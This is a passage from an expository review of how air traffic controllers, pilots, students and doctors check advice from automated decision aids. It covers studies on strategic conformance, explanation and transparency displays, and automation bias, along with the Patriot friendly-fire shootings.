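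Mallard's solution is also not necessarily the best one, because it stops at the first strategy that passes the simulation, even if a later one might produce a shorter path. If a controller asks why neither aircraft should descend, the accurate answer is that changing lanes ranks higher for this class and passed the simulation. This explanation is faithful, but it does not compare the two options.

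The evidence for Mallard is still limited. Controllers and instructors who reviewed its strategies and some example scenarios said that its logic broadly resembled their own. In early tests on a few simplified exercises, it resolved conflicts without causing new ones, but the tests relied on the same simulation that Mallard uses for planning, so any error in that simulation would affect both the plan and the test. Kent and colleagues have not yet put Mallard through the full assessment used for Hawk and Falcon. They warn that a method that treats conflicts in pairs may not handle dense groups of aircraft, and that Mallard cannot create a manoeuvre outside its library. If every strategy fails, it alerts the controller and sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels, which the researchers count as a failure.

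### Controllers who received their own solutions

Kent and colleagues treat resemblance to expert reasoning as a strength. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, examined whether this resemblance makes controllers more likely to accept advice. Strategic conformance is how closely an aid's solution, and the way it appears to have reached it, match the user's own.

An ordinary experiment cannot easily isolate this, because an aid that solves problems differently from a controller may also solve them worse. The MUFASA project, where Westin's research began, avoided this problem by presenting controllers' solutions as automated advice. Sixteen controllers in Ireland first resolved conflicts in a simulator without advice. About two weeks later, they returned and worked with what they thought was an automated aid. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same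 conflict, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers reported that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
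| Average time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Controllers clearly preferred advice in their own style, but they still turned down a quarter of their own solutions.

Westin followed this with three further studies. One tested whether controllers were biased against machines by telling five of them that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. In questionnaires they said they preferred the human adviser, but their decisions in the simulator did not show this preference. Another study gave nine trainees a more informative display. The trainees understood it better, but the display did not change the effect of conformance.

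The third study offers a more convincing explanation. Westin analysed how controllers had solved the same conflict on four occasions. They were fairly consistent in their overall approach, such as which aircraft should pass in front, but not in details such as the direction and size of a turn. A replay of one earlier solution could therefore differ from what the same controller would do two weeks later. Controllers also disagreed with each other, so there is no single human style for an aid to copy.

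MUFASA provides little evidence about whether controllers can check advice, because all of the advice was workable and the researchers told the controllers that it would always solve the conflict. Controllers could reject advice because they preferred another solution, but they could not correctly reject it as unsafe. Acceptance rose from 57.0% in light traffic to 74.6% in heavy traffic, and Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate may partly reflect less checking.

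### Mixed results from MAHALO

A later project, MAHALO, used machine learning to produce some of the advice and varied how much the display revealed about it. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data from 32. Controllers received personal advice based on their own earlier solutions, group advice based on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice that ignored controllers' preferences. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they constructed the personal advice from patterns in that controller's earlier solutions.

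Controllers favoured personal advice in only some comparisons. In one of the two Italian scenarios, they agreed most with the optimised advice and changed it least, altering the distance between the aircraft by 0.54 nautical miles on average, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In Sweden, controllers preferred personal advice to group advice in one scenario and to optimised advice in the other.

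Part of the reason is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. The Italian version aimed to keep aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart and advised early. The Swedish version aimed for more than 10 nautical miles and advised later than most of the personal models. Across the experiments, controllers tended to respond better to optimised advice when its target distance was close to their usual one.

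The display came in three versions. The simplest showed only the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third also stated the aid's target distance in words. More information had no consistent effect on acceptance or agreement, though there was weak evidence that it made responses slightly worse. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the aid's typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra information helped controllers see that the aid's target differed from their own.

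This need not count against transparency. The European Union's project summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, points out that showing people how an aid works should make them less willing to accept poor advice. But in MAHALO, the display mostly revealed a difference in preference. Both 7 and 10 miles exceed the 5-mile minimum, so a controller who changes one to the other has not necessarily caught an error.

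In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew up design guidelines from the project. They conclude that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing, which is little help because controllers have to find out whether it is. They more usefully recommend focusing explanations on cases where the aid and the controller disagree, and explaining why the aid's solution should be better.

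### Explaining a learned policy

Some researchers try to explain advice produced by methods unlike a controller's reasoning. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained an agent by trial and error to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. The aircraft crosses a square 40 nautical miles wide, and at each step the agent turns it 5 degrees left or right, or keeps it straight. During training, the agent loses 200 points if the aircraft enters the zone and gains up to 200 if the aircraft leaves the square near the target.

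A neural network receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. For each of the three actions, it estimates *Q*, the total number of points to expect from then on, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The explanation shows how sensitive that highest estimate is to each input *sᵢ*:

saliency of *sᵢ* = ∂*Q*ₘₐₓ / ∂*sᵢ*.

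The display shows the six results as a bar chart. In a sample flight, the bars for the no-fly zone were longest as the aircraft passed it, and the bar for the target grew afterwards. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

The chart supports less than that, because it shows what affects the estimated points, not what affects the choice between actions. Suppose the estimates are 80 for a left turn, 78 for straight ahead and 75 for a right turn, and being one mile closer to the target would add 10 to all three. The bar for distance would be long, although distance had no influence on the decision to turn left. The bars for the no-fly zone show how the estimate would change if the zone moved, but the zone stays in the same place in the paper's environment, so the network had no opportunity to learn what moving it would do.

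A controller could judge whether the turn was safe from a line on a map showing where the aircraft would go, but not from the chart, even if the chart were perfect. Mehmeti and colleagues present the method as a first step. They used a simulation with no other traffic and did not test the method on controllers.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested an explanation on controllers for an aid that uses a genetic algorithm to search for solutions. Eleven experienced controllers and 10 students saw the aid's solutions in two displays. The plain display, which the researchers called a "black box", showed the proposed path, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other was a heatmap of the paths the algorithm had tried, with green where the aircraft would stay more than 7 nautical miles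 apart and red where they would not.

The heatmap reduced mental workload, as measured from brain activity, and made participants somewhat more willing to use the aid. In interviews, however, the experts favoured the plain "black box" display and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide important information. Their preference may have been reasonable, because the plain display already showed the path and distance a controller needs to judge whether the solution is safe. The heatmap added evidence about whether another turn would also have worked, which participants thought more useful for training and planning than for live control. The researchers measured workload and attitudes but not whether either display helped controllers detect a bad solution.

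### Should advice resemble the controller's own?

Advice in a familiar style is easier to monitor as well as easier to accept. When a controller recognises a manoeuvre, they know what should happen next and can notice when it does not, as the fire officer did in the burning house. If an aid proposes passing behind another aircraft, the controller knows which gap to watch. Westin's consistency study suggests that the aid could offer this benefit by matching each controller's overall approach, while choosing for itself how many degrees to turn the aircraft.

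But an aid that only imitates controllers will tend to miss solutions they rarely use. For example, controllers rarely resolve conflicts at cruising altitude by changing an aircraft's speed. In MUFASA, several said that the simulator's display had made speed changes easier to use and so given them a new way of working. An aid that had learned only from their past decisions would seldom have suggested a speed change. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that copying an individual controller could make air traffic control less efficient, and advise against making imitation the main goal.

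An aid that imitates the controller is most dangerous when the controller is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller would choose an unsafe clearance in 2% of conflicts. If an aid makes unsafe proposals equally often but independently, both will be wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of conflicts. If the aid copies the controller perfectly, both will be wrong in 2%, and each of those unsafe proposals will look right to the controller checking it. Real errors are never fully independent, because some conflicts are difficult for everyone, but the more closely an aid copies the controller, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a clearance is safe.

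Advice can also influence the controller who is supposed to check it. According to CORDIS, MAHALO's advice always changed the path of only one aircraft, although some controllers would have turned both slightly. Once a solution is on the screen, the controller may start from it and never consider the alternative. Comparing it with their own plan is also extra work. Westin points out that controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so advice personalised for one may puzzle the next.

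Designers can take one position for some parts of the advice and the other for the rest. As with the weights in a diversion aid, controllers could set preferences, such as keeping aircraft 8 miles apart instead of 6, but not facts, such as how fast an aircraft can climb. Mallard partly separates the two by taking its strategies from experts and testing them in a simulation that does not depend on the experts' predictions. If the simulation models the wind correctly, Mallard could catch a familiar manoeuvre that would fail in a strong wind, but it would still miss any better manoeuvre that the experts had left out of the library.

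Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO was designed to measure how often controllers reject unsafe advice. To find out whether a familiar style helps controllers check advice or only reassures them, researchers would have to include unsafe clearances, some in the controller's own style and some in another, and count how many of each the controller rejects.

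## How operators check advice in practice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have given people an aid that is usually right, arranged for it to fail, and counted how many noticed. MUFASA and MAHALO did not include this kind of test.

Much of this work concerns automation bias, in which operators rely on an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. An omission error occurs when an operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, such as when a pilot overlooks a rising engine temperature because no warning appears. A commission error occurs when an operator follows wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning.

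### A false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

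A pilot could defend shutting down the engine, because an airliner can fly without one engine and a real fire could destroy the aircraft. But these pilots knew to look for other signs of fire and did not act on that knowledge. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

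The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, between pilots who already differed in attitude, so it cannot show that feeling accountable caused the extra checking. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs they would have expected, though those signs had not been there.

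### What students gained and lost with an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both the benefits and the harms of an aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that prompted them, and the researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

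The aid worked correctly on 88 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt on six that needed a response and a wrong prompt on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with some entries calculated from the published averages.

| | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid prompts a wrong action (6 events) | 6.0 | 2.1 |
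| Total | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. The unaided students had no wrong prompts to follow, so all six of those events were counted as correct in their total. Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them on far more events than it hurt them.

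On average, these students estimated that the aid's prompts were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore show automation bias without overestimating an aid's accuracy. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both types.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each, and pairs did no better than individuals. Displaying the word "Verify" with each prompt also made no difference.

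Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Students who learned about both types of error and how to avoid them averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.31 among students who learned only that they must verify every prompt and 3.84 among those given the usual instructions. Skitka's analysis covers only the events on which the aid failed, so the trained students may have become more reluctant to follow any prompt, including the correct ones.

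### Counting the readings

A commission error alone does not show whether the operator checked the advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded the checking. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, an alarm sounded and an aid offered a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. Each tank level, flow rate and graph stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every reading the student consulted.

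The researchers worked out in advance which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. A simple fault needed two readings and a moderately complex one needed three or four. The most complex faults needed two readings and two actions, because only the system's response to those actions could distinguish between two possible diagnoses. The score was the share of these steps that a student completed between the alarm and the first repair order. The researchers separately counted readings that were relevant but not necessary.

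In the first experiment, 42 students had one of three versions of the aid and 14 had none. Training took several hours. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one.

The students checked thoroughly while the aid was right, completing 93.5% of the necessary steps. Over time, they dropped only readings they did not strictly need. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for simple faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Students whose aid would also carry out the repair skipped the most steps on those complex faults, mostly the extra actions.

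Yet 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Earlier experiments by the same group suggested that participants followed wrong diagnoses mainly because they skipped checks. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 75% in another, and that few participants who had checked everything made this error. The 2012 results fit this explanation less well, because 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it.

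### Looking without noticing

Students who missed the error seem to have gone through the steps of the check without taking in the results. They spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid.

Manzey and colleagues tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had consulted and what those readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without completing the check. Of the five who completed it, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the reading had been much lower. Only one student knew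 that the data contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

The questionnaire results do not fully separate poor attention from poor memory. A student might notice a low reading, accept the diagnosis and later misremember the reading as consistent with it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings, but a reading that contradicts the diagnosis is easier to remember than a routine one. The times from the first experiment support the attention explanation, though the questionnaire evidence for it comes from four people.

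Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had opened all the necessary readings. Records of what operators open, such as those from the NASA diversion studies, can therefore overstate how much they check. The fire officer in the burning house noticed something was wrong because the scene did not match the officer's own expectations. The students may instead have taken their expectations from the aid and then seen what they expected.

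### What experience of failure changes

Half of the students in the second experiment saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. They also completed more of the necessary checks, 97.4% against 92.0% in the groups that worked through the longer session, without taking measurably longer to order a repair.

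Students' trust ratings for the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as it gave correct diagnoses, but they continued to check almost everything. A questionnaire about trust would not have shown this lasting effect on their behaviour. The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20.

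Experience of one type of failure may not protect against another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the rest that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms monitored the system more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly or make fewer commission errors. Similarly, a pilot who has seen a diversion aid use an old weather report may learn to check the weather but not the traffic.

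These experiments lasted hours or days, but a pilot may use an aid for years between failures. The experiments don't show whether one bad diagnosis in training would still affect how the pilot checks the aid's advice after that long.

### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Electronic prescribing systems warn doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested such alerts on 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list of medicines contained one serious mistake. A third of the cases had no alerts, and in another third an alert identified the mistake. In the rest, the system missed the mistake and warned against a safe medicine instead.

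The students could consult a standard drug reference at any time, including directly from each alert. The researchers told them to double-check the alerts and to trust the reference over an alert if the two disagreed.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the real mistake | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Did not prescribe the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

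The alerts strongly influenced the students in both directions. Neither interruptions nor longer case descriptions significantly affected automation bias. But students without alerts missed about half of the mistakes whether the descriptions were short or long, so the longer ones may not have made the task much harder.

The interruptions appeared only while a student was looking at the drug reference, so every interrupted student must have opened it. In the interrupted case with incorrect alerts, 116 of the 120 students opened it. Of those 116, 69 still withheld the safe medicine and 92 missed the real mistake. Some may have looked up a different medicine, so this is weaker evidence of looking without noticing than Manzey and colleagues provide, but it does show that people can open a reliable source without using it to check the advice.

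The students had little experience of prescribing, and nobody could come to harm. Practising doctors may make fewer errors, but Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment in which general practitioners changed correct prescribing decisions to incorrect ones after seeing wrong advice, and other studies that found similar errors in reading mammograms and heart traces. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research up to 2010 and concluded that experts and teams also show automation bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The experiments above suggest that some kinds of training can at least reduce it.

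### The Patriot shootings

The American Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. Its operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. They also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* (2005). The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%, which matches two out of 11.

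The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* gives the official account. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew believed it was heading towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, received no reply, and fired.

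The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the classification, but the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, listed this among several contributory factors. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

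American inquiries found similar weaknesses. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills operators needed to track all the aircraft around them. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The board also criticised the poor performance of the identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors.

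The operators who killed the Tornado crew did attempt a check, but a failure in the aircraft made the result agree with the computer's mistake. Calling this simply automation bias would therefore be misleading.

### Three reasons why checks fail

An operator may lack the means, the time, or an apparent reason to check. The Patriot crew had all three problems to some degree. They lacked independent data, had about a minute, and had training that gave them little reason to doubt the classification. An inquiry into one accident cannot establish how much each problem contributed.

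A lack of means to check the advice cannot explain the results of the laboratory experiments. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, the students in the life-support simulation could open every reading they needed, and the medical students had the drug reference. The Patriot case and the pilots whose table of airports did not include traffic are better evidence about operators who lack the means to check.

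Lack of time is harder to rule out, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while tracking the target, yet those without an aid missed only 3% of the critical events under the same conditions. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, so workload probably makes the problem worse. But Lyell and colleagues found strong effects in students who had only one task at a time.

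The experiments are most relevant to cases where operators don't check because they see no reason to. In the life-support simulation, a single early failure gave students a reason to check, and they kept checking. A display can also make checking seem less necessary. Pilots consulted the source data less often once NASA's diversion planner showed a probability of success. Lack of a reason may also explain why operators look at a reading without noticing a discrepancy, since someone who expects the reading to agree with the aid has little reason to study it.

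### When relying on an aid is reasonable

Checking takes effort, and an operator who checks every piece of advice from a very reliable aid will waste much of that effort. Relying on the aid can therefore be sensible even though it sometimes leads to an error. An experiment that counts only those errors will make this reliance look unreasonable.

The figures partly support this reply. Skitka's students were right more often with the aid than without it. In the first life-support experiment, students with an aid diagnosed about 98% of the faults correctly, even counting the one the aid got wrong, compared with about 91% for students without an aid. The prescribing results support a similar conclusion. If students still missed 8.3% of the mistakes that the system flagged and 77.8% of those it did not, alerts would reduce the total number missed as long as the system flagged more than about 41%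 of all mistakes. This calculation leaves out harm from false alerts.

But an aid can be worth having even if it isn't worth following blindly, because operators can usually use it and still check it. A further check is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, and those who relied on the aid did not track the target any better with the attention they saved. The students who had seen an early failure checked more without measurably slowing down. In both cases, not checking seems to have saved little.

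Reliability also gives no licence to ignore contrary evidence once the operator has seen it. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a gauge 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and only two diagnoses are possible and equally likely beforehand. If the aid and the gauge disagree, the probability that the gauge is right is

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 84%.

Following the aid at that point would be a mistake unless wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly following it. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater because it defeats a previously good reason for belief. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the term in discussing when people defer to automated systems.

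To tell reasonable reliance from bias, a study needs to measure more than the number of errors:

- how often the aid is wrong, and how often the operator believes it is
- what a check costs in time and in performance on other tasks, and what an undetected error would cost
- which evidence the operator consulted, compared with a standard set in advance, and whether the operator took it in
- how the same people, or a comparable group, perform on the same cases without the aid.

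Manzey and colleagues come closest to this, although they did not quantify the consequences of errors. Some of their results look like good judgement, such as students skipping readings they did not need. Looking at readings without taking them in does not, because an operator who does this spends the time and effort of a full check with almost no chance of finding the error, which is worse than relying on the aid without checking.

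A study could also vary the stakes and the aid's error rate separately. Operators who rely on an aid for good reasons should check more when either one rises, provided they know about the change. If they check equally little whether a missed error would cause a delay of a few minutes or the loss of an aircraft, the aid's good record does not explain their behaviour.

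## Displays that show an aid's goals, reasons and predictions

In the life-support experiments, students had to open the readings one at a time and compare them with the aid's diagnosis. Designers can save operators some of this work by displaying the aid's goals, reasons and predictions beside its advice. Human-factors researchers call this transparency. Some engineers use the word in almost the opposite sense, to describe a tool so unobtrusive that its user stops noticing it.

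### The three levels

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which based their displays on the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published this model in 2014. The model's three levels roughly match Endsley's perceiving, understanding and projecting, but they describe what the operator learns about the aid.

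In this invented mission, an operator can send either a drone or a ground vehicle to search an area. A thunderstorm lies on the drone's route. Lower numbers are better.

| | Weight | Drone | Ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to arrive | 45% | 30 + 14 for the storm = 44 | 42 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 25 | 20 |
| Fuel | 10% | 30 | 35 |

The right choice is the vehicle that wins on capabilities with the greater combined weight, however narrow each win is. The ground vehicle wins on time and discoverability, so it beats the drone by 90% to 10%. A display could show the following at each level:

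- Level 1, goals and proposed action: send the ground vehicle; time and discoverability matter most.
- Level 2, reasons: the ground vehicle is better on time and discoverability, and poorer on fuel.
- Level 3, predicted outcomes and uncertainty: the storm will delay the drone by 14 minutes, give or take four, so it should arrive two minutes after the ground vehicle.

Without Level 3, an operator cannot know that the recommendation depends on a narrow margin. If the storm delays the drone by less than 12 minutes, the drone arrives first and is better on both time and fuel, which makes it the right choice by 55% to 45%.

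Designers disagree about which information belongs to which level, so two displays described as level 3 can differ greatly.

### How an error becomes visible

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments on missions like this one. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes the task. A map shows two uninhabited vehicles, their routes and their scores for time, discoverability and fuel. It also shows four environmental factors, such as storms, each with a symbol and the size of its effect. A factor affects a vehicle only if it is on that vehicle's route. An aid called the Recommender names one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant has 24 to 60 seconds, depending on the experiment, to choose one, and then learns whether the Recommender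 was right.

The most basic display adds only a table of the weights. The fullest also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability and shows a bar chart of the Recommender's calculations. The symbols of the factors the Recommender counted appear above each bar, with the amounts it added or subtracted. The chart gives each effect as a single number, without the range that the model's third level calls for.

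The Recommender makes two kinds of error. In the invented mission, it might miss the storm. The map would then show a storm on the drone's route, but the chart would show 30 minutes for the drone with no storm symbol above it. Or it might count the storm but add 10 minutes instead of 14, and the chart would show "+10" and a total of 40. Either error would make the drone look faster than the ground vehicle, so the Recommender would wrongly name the drone as Plan A. A participant can find both errors by comparing the chart with the map.

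Some errors leave the recommendation correct. If the Recommender added 13 minutes, the drone's total would be 43, and the ground vehicle would still be the right recommendation. The researchers included errors like this so that participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they saw a mistake.

The chart resembles the certificates that Fok and Weld describe, because comparing two sets of symbols takes less work than solving the mission. If their argument applies here, people who have the chart should reject wrong advice more often.

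### More right advice accepted, no more wrong advice caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the full one. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

| | Basic display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
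| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |

Based on these rates, overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%, almost entirely because students accepted correct advice more often. Students also reported a lower workload and more trust with the full display. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time, taking about 14 seconds for each correct choice. So with the basic display, the Recommender seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate.

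Two changes could lie behind the table: students may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or more inclined to agree. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a stronger inclination to agree. With the full display, *d*′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and *c* fell from −0.25 to −0.39. Both changes make people accept more right advice. For wrong advice they work against each other, and here they roughly cancelled out.

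According to the formulas, applied to the average rates in the table, students would have accepted 89% of the right advice and rejected 77% of the wrong advice if their discrimination had improved by the same amount and their inclination to agree had not changed. Overall accuracy would still have been about 86%. The students' greater inclination to agree was therefore harmless if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, but not if following wrong advice can destroy a vehicle while refusing right advice wastes a little fuel.

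Gegoff and colleagues had earlier divided 193 participants into four groups, with a Recommender that was 65% or 90% reliable and a medium or full display. The medium display showed the final scores but not how the Recommender had calculated them. Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and the researchers counted an acceptance as correct only if that judgement was right too. By this stricter standard, correct acceptances rose from 88% with the medium display to 94% with the full one, and correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18. With the medium display, people accepted correct advice less often from the less reliable Recommender, but the full display removed this difference.

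The full display did not help people reject wrong recommendations from the more reliable Recommender. People with the full display correctly rejected 76% of wrong recommendations when the Recommender was 65% reliable, but 65% when it was 90% reliable. People with the medium display rejected 67% of the more reliable Recommender's wrong recommendations. The evidence that reliability made a difference with the full display is moderate, because the planned comparison was significant but the general test for an interaction between display and reliability was not. Each person also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations from the more reliable Recommender.

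The chart exposes the Recommender's errors but did not help people catch more of them, perhaps because they could read the Recommender's answer from it without working out their own. Participants with only the weights had to work out the better vehicle from the map, and could then compare their answer with the advice. Participants with the chart decided faster, which fits this explanation but also fits a simpler one, that the chart makes right advice quicker to confirm. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell from their data whether people skipped the extra information or looked at it without understanding it. They recommend tracking eye movements or hiding the information until people ask for it, much as Manzey and colleagues did with their readings.

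An omission may also be especially hard to see. In the maze experiments, one display coloured the path from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who used it accepted a wrong exit. The Recommender's chart has no such marking, and an aid that has missed a storm cannot mark what it missed.

### Letting people choose the fuller display

People might study the reasons more carefully if they asked for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The Recommender was right 80% of the time. In some missions the researchers chose the display, and in others the students could choose between the basic and the full one. The full display appeared at once and did not clutter the screen.

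Students chose it in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it, and 16 chose it every time. Being able to choose did not make them more accurate than having either display throughout.

In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty before they saw the advice. Missions where they then chose the full display had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes made almost no difference. Students chose the full display in 40% of missions marked high-risk, where wrong choices cost them more of their cash bonus, and in 37% of low-risk missions, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had been weighing the drawbacks of checking against the loss it might prevent, they should have asked for more information when a mistake would cost more. However, losing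 more of a bonus is a poor substitute for losing an aircraft, and an earlier study that used the same method did find more checking at higher stakes.

The full display helped less here than in the group's earlier work. When the researchers chose the display, students again accepted more right advice with the full one, but they were not significantly better at telling right advice from wrong in either experiment, nor did they reject significantly more wrong advice. In the first experiment, they rejected the most wrong advice with the basic display, though the difference was not significant.

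Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments, including these two, and found that people with fuller displays were better at telling right advice from wrong and accepted more of the right advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender more. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the advice overall.

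This is good evidence of a benefit on this task, but it comes from one group's work on one family of displays. All four earlier experiments in the pool found better discrimination, so the pool appears to leave out a 2021 study of several uninhabited vehicles by Bhaskara and colleagues. According to the 2024 paper, greater transparency in that study worsened discrimination and reduced correct rejections.

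### Showing how confident the aid is

A display can also show the probability that the advice is right, without giving reasons. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students saw on each mission whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance that the advice was right, and the labels were accurate.

Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not, with either display. They did use them, though:

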